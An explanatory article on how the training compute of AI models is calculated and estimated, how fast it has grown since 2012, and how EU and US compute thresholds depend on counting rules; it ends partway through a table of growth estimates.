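# Training compute since 2012: how fast it has grown, how it is measured, and how it shapes data and planning choices

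## What is training compute, and why is it tracked?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers use it to compare models of different kinds and dates, and some regulators have written compute thresholds into their rules. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the training compute of notable models (roughly, those that set a record or that many people cite or use) has risen about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Its data come from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that keeps a database of AI models going back to 1950. In 2012, the image-recognition network AlexNet took about 5e17 operations (5 followed by 17 zeros) to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took 9.4e26.

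The count normally covers the run that produced the finished model, including any later fine-tuning, but not the experiments that came before it. Leaving out those experiments can change which of two models ranks higher. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, but probably more to develop it when experiments are included.

### What happens in a training run

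A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, and training is a search for good values for them. The number of parameters is usually written as N.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The web-page dataset in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens. That is about 0.7 words per token, close to the common rule of thumb of three quarters of a word. The number of tokens a model trains on is written D. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it.

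Training proceeds in steps, and each step has three parts:

1. In the forward pass, a batch of examples goes through the network, which produces predictions. The software compares them with the right answers and computes a single number for the error, called the loss.
2. In the backward pass, the software works back from the loss through the layers of the network. For every parameter it calculates how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly.
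3. In the update, it shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

The process then repeats with the next batch. AlexNet trained on batches of 128 images and went through 1.2 million images about 90 times, which comes to about 840,000 updates.

Using the finished model is called inference, and it needs only the forward pass. Nothing flows backward and no parameter changes.

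Training compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP/s is the rate at which a machine performs these operations. The two are easy to mix up because, as the online textbook *How to Scale Your Model* points out, many authors write "FLOPs" when they mean operations per second. Older papers also use the petaflop/s-day, which is the work a machine running at 1e15 FLOP/s does in one day, or 8.64e19 FLOP.

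### Six operations per parameter per token

A simple formula gives the training compute of most language models. It comes from counting the operations that involve one parameter when the model processes one token.

In the forward pass, the computer multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations. In the backward pass, it calculates how the loss depends on the parameter, which is used to update the parameter, and how the loss depends on the incoming number, which is used to continue the calculation in the layer below. Each of these takes another multiplication and addition, so the backward pass takes four operations and the total is six.

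*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of *How to Scale Your Model*, gives the same argument for a whole layer at once. A layer with p inputs and m outputs has p × m parameters. Running t tokens through it is a matrix multiplication that costs 2pmt operations, and the backward pass requires two more matrix multiplications of the same size. The sum is 6pmt, which is six times the parameters times the tokens. Adding up the layers gives

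C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP.

The formula is an approximation that leaves out the parameter update and attention. The update takes a few operations per parameter, but only once per batch. A standard batch in the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues held about half a million tokens, so the update's share of the compute is negligible. Attention is a more serious omission. It is the part of a transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models) that relates each token to the others in the same passage, and it takes more compute per token as the passage gets longer. By the textbook's estimate, a model whose layers are about 8,000 numbers wide would have to train on passages of some 64,000 tokens before attention took as much compute as everything else. The error is small on short passages, but the formula gives too low a figure for training on very long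 documents.

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, makes a good worked example because the company published both numbers. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, list 175 billion parameters (174.6 billion, to be more exact) and 300 billion training tokens:

6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11 ≈ 3.15e23 FLOP

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" lists the training compute of the largest GPT-3 model as 3.14e23 FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A machine sustaining 1e15 FLOP/s would have needed about ten years to train it. This figure leaves out attention operations because they typically accounted for less than a tenth of the total.

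By the same reasoning, inference takes two operations per parameter per token, a third as many as training. GPT-3 would have had to process about 900 billion tokens for its users before inference had taken as many operations as training.

For mixture-of-experts models, a common design, N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters. Engineers split parts of such a network into many parallel blocks, called "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. The parameters in the other blocks add no operations for that token. Trinity Large, one of the models whose compute *ÜberWeb* (2026) tabulates, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any token, and it trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × 1.3e10 × 1.7e13, or 1.3e24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give an answer thirty times too high. Parameter counts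 alone are a poor guide to training compute. Trinity Large took about four times as much compute as GPT-3 with less than a tenth of the active parameters, because its developers used so much more text.

Researchers still use the rule in this form. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies it to pretraining and counts compute separately for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model produces attempts and the training software adjusts it based on their scores. This stage needs its own count because the model has to generate the attempts before it can learn from them.

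### From AlexNet to GPT-6 Astra

AlexNet won the 2012 edition of an annual image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it in five to six days on two GTX 580s, graphics cards (GPUs) sold for video games, with 3 gigabytes of memory each. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, they wrote that the main limits on the network's size were the GPUs' memory and how long they were willing to train it.

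In 2018 OpenAI estimated AlexNet's training compute in two ways for *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a survey of the compute behind well-known results. Counting operations gave 4.7e17 FLOP, and multiplying the GPUs' speed by the days they ran, with an allowance for idle time, gave 5e17. The 6ND rule would have multiplied six by AlexNet's 60 million parameters and the number of images it processed, giving only about 4e16. That is too low because the rule is meant for networks that use each parameter once per token, while image networks of this type apply the same parameters repeatedly across each picture. One image takes about 750 million multiply-and-add pairs, or twelve per parameter.

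GPT-6 Astra took far more compute to train than GPT-3, but the figure of 9.4e26 is much less certain than GPT-3's. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the parameter count, so outsiders cannot simply apply 6ND. Epoch AI estimated the figure from other evidence. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (September 2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the training run was the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs.

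The estimate is nearly two billion times AlexNet's total, so even a large error would hardly change the comparison. Krizhevsky's two graphics cards, running as they did in 2012, would need about 28 million years to do that much computation. The number of chips rose by a factor of about 50,000, and faster chips and longer training account for the remaining factor of nearly 40,000.

### Growth factors, doubling times and orders of magnitude

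Writers on this subject express growth in three ways, and the same trend can look quite different in each. If a quantity grows by a factor g every year, then:

- its doubling time in months is 12 / log₂(g);
- it gains log₁₀(g) orders of magnitude a year, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten;
- going the other way, a doubling time of d months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year.

Training compute for notable models grows 4.3-fold a year, according to Our World in Data. The base-2 logarithm of 4.3 is about 2.1, so compute doubles about 2.1 times a year, or once every 5.7 months. The base-10 logarithm is 0.63, so compute takes about 19 months to grow tenfold.

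The table converts that rate and three others from the literature. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found a doubling time of about 20 months before 2010 and about 6 months afterwards. OpenAI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months after 2012.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Time to grow tenfold |
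|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 1.5× | 0.18 | 5.5 years |
| 6 months | 4× | 0.60 | 20 months |
| 5.7 months | 4.3× | 0.63 | 19 months |
| 3.4 months | 11.5× | 1.06 | 11 months |

Small differences in the annual growth rate compound into large ones. Over fourteen years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 270 million, while fivefold growth multiplies it by about 6 billion. The two models above are about fourteen years apart, and the difference in their compute implies growth of 4.6-fold a year. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is consistent with growth of four- to fivefold a year.

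### Why compute, and which models count

At the start of its 2018 survey, OpenAI named three factors that drive progress in AI: better algorithms, data, and the compute available for training. It tracked compute because compute is "unusually quantifiable", whereas algorithms and data are hard to track. It counted the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a chip or the capacity of a data centre, because it thought this number was the most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are.

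Most later work has adopted this account, and Sevilla and colleagues open with nearly the same words. It is a reasonable starting point, though the three factors overlap. The compute figure already includes the amount of data, as the D in 6ND, so "data" as a separate factor mostly means its quality and kind. Algorithmic progress can also be measured, up to a point. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) held performance fixed and measured the compute needed to reach it. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times fewer operations than in 2012. But this measure also relies on training compute, which rather supports OpenAI's point about what is easy to count.

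Training compute is easy to count, but it is only an input, and some of the most important advances needed very little of it. The original transformer, introduced in a 2017 paper, would not have stood out on a chart of training compute. OpenAI's survey puts it at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or about 8e18 FLOP, which is about sixteen times AlexNet's total and one forty-thousandth of GPT-3's.

Any trend also depends on which models go into it. Most of the growth figures in circulation describe the models that Epoch AI marks as notable, 1,102 of the more than 3,700 in its database. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies if it meets any one of these tests:

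- more than 5,000 citations (an older description on Epoch AI's site has 1,000);
- a training cost of more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than one million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time on a recognised benchmark or another task of real interest;
- comparable historical significance, or a case that Epoch AI's staff judge to be equally strong.

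Epoch AI's list of notable models leans towards large ones because the cost test is close to a test of compute, and because Epoch AI prefers the version that took the most compute when a model comes in several sizes. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models have no compute figure, and that many of these are the newest leading models.

Developers use training compute for planning as well as record-keeping. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) observe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers often know their compute budget in advance, from the number of chips they have and how long they can use them. They then look for the model size (N) and amount of data (D) that give the lowest error for that budget (C). This approach assumes that developers run short of compute before anything else.

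## How is a model's training compute measured?

A developer that plans a training run around a compute budget knows how much compute the run used. Outsiders have to rely on what the developer publishes, which may be the total, the model's size and amount of training data, or only the number of chips. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* lists five kinds of evidence behind the figures in Epoch AI's database: a total from the developer, a count of operations, details of the hardware, the cost of training, and scores on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). The later kinds are generally less reliable because they require more guesswork.

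### The developer's own figure

A developer's total is usually the best evidence because the developer knows all the inputs, even if it uses the same arithmetic as an outsider. If the developer also publishes the parameter and token counts, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, readers can check the total with 6ND.

The main risk for a reader is that developers count operations differently. Modern chips can multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum in one instruction, called a fused multiply-add. Some developers count this as one operation and others as two, so the same run's reported compute can be twice as large in one paper as in another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the database's methods, counts it as two because chip makers usually state speeds that way.

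### Counting operations

If a developer describes the network and the data but doesn't report the total training compute, others can calculate it by counting operations. For most language models, it is enough to multiply six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens (6ND). For other networks, they count the operations in the forward pass layer by layer, triple that count to include the backward pass, and multiply by the number of examples and the number of passes over the data.

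OpenAI's count for AlexNet, in the appendix to its 2018 survey, starts from the multiply-and-add pairs that one image requires:

7.5e8 pairs × 2 operations × 3 × 1.2e6 images × 90 passes ≈ 4.9e17 FLOP

OpenAI's published result is slightly lower, at 0.0054 petaflop/s-days or 4.7e17 FLOP, presumably because it started from less rounded inputs.

The short formula, 6ND, overestimates the training compute of the original transformer. Epoch AI adds up the layers and gets 3.1e8 FLOP for one token's forward pass. Tripling that and multiplying by 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens gives 7.0e18 FLOP. The 6ND rule, with all 213 million parameters, gives 9.6e18, over a third too much. The error comes from the two embedding tables that turn each token into a list of numbers. They hold about 62 million parameters, but the computer only looks up a row in them and does no multiplication. These tables make up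 a much smaller share of a very large model, so the error shrinks.

Epoch AI prefers counting operations to estimating compute from hardware when it can do either. Counting requires no assumption about how busy the chips were, but it does require the number of parameters and the amount of data, and developers often disclose neither.

### Chips, time and utilisation

The alternative is to start from the machines:

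C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large training runs at 30–50%, and OpenAI assumed 33% for GPUs in most of its 2018 estimates.

Each of AlexNet's two GPUs had a peak of 1.58e12 FLOP/s, and OpenAI took 5.5 days as the training time:

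2 chips × 1.58e12 FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0e17 FLOP

That equals OpenAI's figure of 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, which is about 7% more than it got by counting operations. The close agreement is partly luck, since the utilisation was a guess. For Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system, counting gave 0.30 petaflop/s-days and GPU time gave 0.25. For a project that trained 12,800 small networks in search of a good design, counting gave 22 and GPU time gave 31. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. The arithmetic can also be wrong. The inputs OpenAI published for Seq2Seq, a translation network, multiply to 1.1e19 FLOP, about 50% more than the 7.3e18 it reported.

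DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published enough to run the same check on a modern open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.664 million hours of pretraining on Nvidia H800 chips. Counting gives

6 × 3.7e10 × 1.48e13 ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP

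An H800 has a peak of about 9.9e14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At full speed, the chips would have done 9.5e24 FLOP in that time. At 30–50% utilisation, they would have done 2.8e24 to 4.7e24 FLOP, a range that includes the count. Dividing the count by the full-speed total gives a utilisation of about 35%.

The choice of peak speed matters as much as the utilisation. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high. An outsider who used the 8-bit peak with the usual 30–50% utilisation would have estimated 5.7e24 to 9.5e24 FLOP, roughly two to three times too much. When a developer does not state the number format, the estimator has to guess it. In Epoch AI's example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on a single GPU, the unknown format alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

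Chip hours can also include work that a count of operations leaves out. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to count compute under the European Union's AI Act, estimate that an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters used 6.5e23 FLOP. The estimate assumes 50% utilisation over the 370,000 H100 hours given in the model's documentation. By 6ND, a model of that size would have to train on about 110 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other language model in the same annex. Either the real utilisation was far below 50%, or the hours covered other work, such as running a larger model to teach the small one. Estimates from chip hours should be cross-checked this way whenever the other numbers are available.

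### Cost and benchmark scores

An estimator who starts from the cost of a run first divides it by the price of a chip-hour to get chip-hours, then applies the hardware formula. If a developer says a run cost $10 million and a chip-hour costs $2, the run used 5 million chip-hours, or about 7e24 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation. At $4 an hour, the estimate is half that. The estimator also has to know whether the $10 million covers only the final run or also includes salaries and experiments, and a company that owns its chips may not have an hourly price.

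When even the cost is unknown, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's benchmark scores. It collects models whose training compute and scores are known, and for each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a model would normally need to reach the new model's score. It checks the method by leaving out some of the scores and seeing whether the estimates hold up. Where it can, it combines the result with what it knows about the developer's chips.

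This method assumes that a model needed the normal amount of compute to reach its score. If a developer finds a better training method, its model will score higher than its compute would suggest, and the estimate will be too high. Epoch AI reduces this error by fitting its curves to models of similar efficiency. For leading language models from 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Estimates are also less precise near the top of a benchmark, where the curve flattens and a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute.

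These estimates assume a relationship between compute and performance, so they can't be used to study how one affects the other. Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude them from such studies.

### How far off an estimate can be

Epoch AI gives each model in its database one of three confidence labels. Each label stands for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The table shows these ranges for an estimate of 1e26 FLOP. It also gives examples of evidence from the description that Our World in Data reproduces.

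| Label | 90% range | Range around 1e26 FLOP | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3× | 3.3e25 to 3e26 | The developer states the number of chips and the training time |
| Likely | within 10× | 1e25 to 1e27 | A detailed leak, or the size of a data centre |
| Speculative | within 31× | 3.2e24 to 3.1e27 | The compute of other models with similar capabilities |

The "confident" range, a factor of three either way, is wider than necessary for a well-documented run. If a developer reported using 30,000 H100s for 45 days, plausible utilisation rates of 30% to 50% would give estimates from 3.5e25 to 5.8e25 FLOP, so the highest would be less than twice the lowest.

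A "speculative" figure is far less precise, with the top of its range about a thousand times the bottom. The true value could therefore be about 31 times higher or lower than the estimate. At growth of 4.3-fold a year, training compute takes about two years and four months to rise by that factor, so a speculative estimate can place a model more than two years too early or too late on the trend. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is speculative because it depends on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

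The label describes the least certain of the values recorded for a model, which include its parameter count and dataset size as well as its compute. When the dataset size is unknown, a model can have a low-certainty label even if its developer reported the compute exactly.

### Which operations count

All these methods depend on agreement about which computation to include in the total. The choice was obvious for AlexNet, but developers now train models in several stages, often on text that other models wrote, and different people include different parts of that computation.

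**Low-precision arithmetic.** Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Epoch AI makes no adjustment for precision, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one, and for some older models it counts operations on whole numbers. The European Commission also tells developers to count all operations equally. This rule is simple because nobody has to decide how many 8-bit operations are worth one 16-bit operation. But a developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can double its measured training compute with the same chips in the same time. Part of any growth in measured compute may therefore come from the use of lower-precision operations.

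Epoch AI's descriptions differ on whether training compute includes fine-tuning. The description on Our World in Data's site defines training compute as "pretrain + finetune". On its methods page, Epoch AI includes pretraining and any pretrained model used as a component in the total, but records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. The difference is negligible for most older models because their fine-tuning took so little compute. It matters more for recent models with a long reinforcement learning (RL) stage.

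When a model writes synthetic training data or produces attempts during RL, it runs forward passes that don't change any parameters. Leaving these passes out of the count can miss much of the compute. Suppose a developer generates four attempts of equal length and trains only on the best one. For a model with N parameters, generation takes 2N operations per token and training takes 6N. For each token of attempt length, generating all four attempts takes 8N operations and training on the best takes another 6N. Counting only the training would include 6N of the 14N operations, or less than half.

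Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. By the same reasoning, the compute for a model's attempts during RL would count, including failed attempts. The guidelines exempt the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, since a developer may be unable to tell such data apart from other public text.

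In **distillation**, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, called the parent. Counting the parent's training compute in the small model's total would make a model that took little compute to train look enormous, and would count the same operations again for every small model with that parent. Leaving it out makes the small model look far more efficient than it could have been without the parent. The annex to the guidelines lists the parent's training among the things that developers need not count towards the Act's higher threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, says that a distilled model still counts as a general-purpose model, the category set by the lower threshold, if the larger original did. Both readings could be right because they concern different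 thresholds, but a developer close to either one would want the Commission to clarify.

The Commission lets developers exclude compute that helped only by teaching people something, such as compute used for exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data. A run that crashed and was restarted from scratch would presumably be excluded too. If the developer reuses parameters from an earlier run as a starting point, it must include the compute that produced them. Discarded samples also count, because generating them was a necessary step in making the model's training data, while the failed experiments only informed its designers.

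To save memory, training software often deletes the intermediate results of the forward pass and calculates them again during the backward pass. The Commission also excludes this repeated work, which is large enough to confuse a comparison. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token, making eight instead of six. The chips do perform these extra operations, so an estimate from hardware may include them, while 6ND does not.

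### Compute thresholds in law

These choices have legal consequences because several governments use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The thresholds set by the EU and by the American states that do this differ by a factor of ten.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP. Developers of such models have extra duties, including risk assessments and incident reports. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a lower figure of 1e23 FLOP, which helps to identify general-purpose models. The Commission chose this figure because it is typical of models with about a billion parameters. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

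For models below the systemic-risk threshold, developers need to count only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. To test whether a model crosses the threshold, they must count "cumulative" compute, which includes pretraining, fine-tuning, synthetic data generation and, as a general rule, everything else that adds to the model's capabilities. They can count operations or estimate compute from the hardware used, and the European Commission asks for accuracy within 30%. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects an estimate before the main training run begins, because developers reserve the chips in advance. The notification should give the total to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it.

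The Act is aimed at models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A model above the threshold is only presumed to do so, and its developer can argue that it does not. That argument should get easier for models just above 1e25 as the most advanced models move further beyond that level. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is already 94 times the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. By the count above, DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of the threshold amount.

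The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission had no power to punish violations until 2 August 2026. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

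In the United States, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). A 2023 executive order had included compute thresholds but left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward them, so a developer might have kept pretraining just below a threshold and done the rest of the training as fine-tuning. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

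California closed that gap in Senate Bill 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 "integer or floating-point operations". This wording rules out the argument that low-precision whole-number arithmetic is exempt. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, developers must count the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The definition does not address synthetic data, parent models or failed runs, so the counting rules are much less settled under Californian law than under the Commission's guidelines.

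The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act uses the same threshold and the same sentence about what to include. An earlier version of the bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Legislators dropped that clause, so a small model distilled from a very capable one can fall outside the definition.

California's law took effect in January 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York began registering developers in November and that they have until 1 January 2027 to sign up. Illinois has also passed a law, which takes effect in 2027. A developer's legal duties do not depend on compute alone, since New York's law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million and California reserves its heaviest duties for developers above the same figure.

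A fixed threshold covers more models every year. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure is very uncertain, ranging from about 10 in the conservative scenario to 80 in the aggressive one. California legislators anticipated this growth and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting no later than 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition. The department must consider whether people outside the company could verify that a model is covered, which is difficult while developers keep their compute totals secret.

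### What developers do not publish

About half of all notable models have no compute figure, and some of these are older releases. Of the 70 notable base models from 2023, Epoch AI had a figure for 44. (A base model here is one with its own training run, so later versions built on it do not count separately.) In 2018, OpenAI had already found that some papers left out the details needed for a compute figure and that their authors could not disclose them.

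Disclosure laws have barely changed this. Under the AI Act, developers must record the computational resources they used and give the AI Office that record on request. The summary they must publish covers only the content of the training data, so the regulator may learn a figure that researchers have to estimate. California requires a public report for each new frontier model that covers its release date, languages, intended uses and several other items, but not its training compute.

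Most of the figures on Our World in Data's chart of training compute are indirect estimates by Epoch AI, and some could be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. In December 2026, Our World in Data argued that companies should have to publish their models' training compute. Its article, *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler, 2026), points out that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for openness and that their companies already have the data.

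Their main argument is that without the leading companies' figures, outsiders cannot tell whether recent AI progress has come mostly from more compute or from better methods, which makes future progress hard to forecast. More compute requires chips from a handful of factories and electricity from grids that take years to expand, so shortages could slow progress if compute has driven most of it. Better methods don't face these limits. If they have driven most of the progress, it could continue at speed and leave governments little time to react.

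This is a good reason to want the numbers, and benchmark-based estimates cannot replace them because those estimates assume the answer. But a single total per model would not settle the question, because it would leave out the compute used for experiments. For a model like GPT-5, that omission would make the better methods seem to have required less compute than they did. Publication would help most if companies also reported their experiments and followed common counting rules, which could start from the Commission's annex.

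In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. California law lets developers redact their public reports for similar reasons, namely to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redaction as far as those concerns allow.

The competitive argument for secrecy is stronger for parameter and token counts than for total compute. Those counts would show a rival how the developer divided its compute budget, which is the result of expensive experiments. The total leaves that division unclear. By the 6ND formula, 1e26 FLOP could mean 1 trillion active parameters and about 17 trillion tokens, or 200 billion active parameters and 83 trillion tokens. The total would still give rivals an idea of how efficient the developer's methods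 are, since they can see how well the model performs. Our World in Data wants the public to have this same information, so a rule that gave researchers the total would have to give it to competitors too.

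## How fast has training compute grown since 2012?

Training compute has grown a little over fourfold a year for notable models since 2010, and about fivefold a year for the largest language models since 2020. Earlier estimates were much further apart. OpenAI's 2018 figure implied growth of 11.5-fold a year, while a critic calculated in 2021 that the largest training runs had less than doubled in three years. Most of the disagreement comes from which models and dates each estimate covers, and two Go-playing systems from 2017 account for a surprisingly large share of it.

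### How researchers fit a trend

When a quantity grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises in a straight line. Researchers therefore plot the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and look for the line

log₁₀(C) = a + b × t

where C is training compute in FLOP and t is the date in years. They choose a and b to make the squared vertical distances between the models and the line as small as possible in total. The slope, b, is the growth in orders of magnitude a year, so the growth factor is 10^b.

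Individual models can be very far from the trend line. In its list of notable models, Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5.0e26 FLOP to train. This is about 50,000 times the figure for FGN, an earth-science model that Google DeepMind released less than a month earlier. Release date accounts for only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute across the 428 models in the fit. The estimated growth rate is still fairly precise, with a 90% interval of 4.3- to 5.2-fold a year, because the fit includes so many models spread over 15 years.

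That interval comes from a standard formula, but other studies resample the data instead. Sevilla and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples from their dataset, with some models appearing more than once in a sample and others not at all. They fitted a line to each sample and took the middle 95% of the slopes as their interval. They also multiplied every compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two to allow for errors in those estimates.

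Neither method detects errors that all go in the same direction. Suppose the estimates were right in 2012 but gradually drifted to three times too high by 2026. True growth of 4.0-fold a year would then look like 4.3-fold. The error is small because it is spread over fourteen years, so a long trend can be fairly reliable even when the figures for single models are not. The same drift over three years would make 4.0-fold growth look like 5.8-fold.

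A single straight line also assumes that the growth rate never changed. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI compared it with three alternatives:

- a line with a kink, where the slope changes on some date;
- two separate lines with a jump between them;
- a curve on which growth keeps accelerating.

For the curves with a kink or a jump, Epoch AI tried different dates for the change and kept the best-fitting one that left at least ten models on each side. A more flexible curve will nearly always fit more closely, so Epoch AI compared the curves using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalises each extra adjustable number. Lower scores are better, and Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, counts a difference of 5 to 10 as strong evidence for the lower-scoring curve.

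### Estimates from 2018 to 2026

OpenAI's 2018 survey, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, covered 15 well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time. From AlexNet to DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, compute rose 300,000-fold in about five years, which is about 18 doublings, or one every 3.4 months. In 2019, OpenAI added older results going back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012, close to Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). The older figures are meant to be accurate only to an order of magnitude. AI's periods of enthusiasm and disappointment had little effect on the trend.

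*"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a LessWrong post by alexlyzhov (2021), was the first serious challenge to the 3.4-month doubling time. alexlyzhov added newer models to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. GPT-3 had used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. By 2021, a model on OpenAI's trend line would have used about 100 times as much as GPT-3.

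This conclusion depended partly on AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft II. An earlier estimate of 2.4e24 FLOP, based on the assumption that DeepMind had trained 600 agents (copies of the system that play against each other) for 14 days, would have put AlphaStar roughly on OpenAI's line. alexlyzhov used the figures in DeepMind's later paper, 12 agents for 44 days, and got 2.0e23 FLOP. Another commenter thought this was still more than three times too high because of a confusion between single chips and boards that hold several. Epoch AI now lists 1.1e23 FLOP. The slowdown still appears with either 2.0e23 or 1.1e23 FLOP.

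In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues assembled a much larger dataset of 123 models and split the recent ones into two groups. The training compute of 72 "regular-scale" models doubled every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022. The training compute of 16 "large-scale" models, a group that began with AlphaGo in late 2015, doubled every 9.9 months. They warned that the slower growth in the second group might be noise because it contained so few models.

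By 2024, Epoch AI had training compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010. Compute grew 4.1-fold a year, and no other curve fit clearly better than a straight line on a log scale, which represents a constant growth rate. Allowing the growth rate to change once worsened the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, by about 6 points. Growth since February 2022 was 4.4-fold a year, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8, so growth could have sped up or slowed down considerably without the data showing it.

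The result was different for models in the top 10 by compute when released. Their training compute grew 5.3-fold a year overall, but adding a kink to the trend line improved the BIC by 21 points and did better than a straight line in every resample. The kink fit best at January 2018, after which growth was about 4.2-fold a year. Lohn had already found a similar slowdown in models with at least a tenth of the previous record's compute, where a kink improved the BIC by 32 points.

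The newest figures are close to these. Our World in Data puts growth for notable models at 4.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's own chart of that trend, with data up to September 2025, gives 4.4-fold in its summary and 4.7-fold in its regression table. The difference hardly matters given the uncertainty interval. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models, here the top 5 by compute, has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four- to sixfold).

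| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 addendum | Older well-known results | 1959–2012 | 1.4× | about 2 years |
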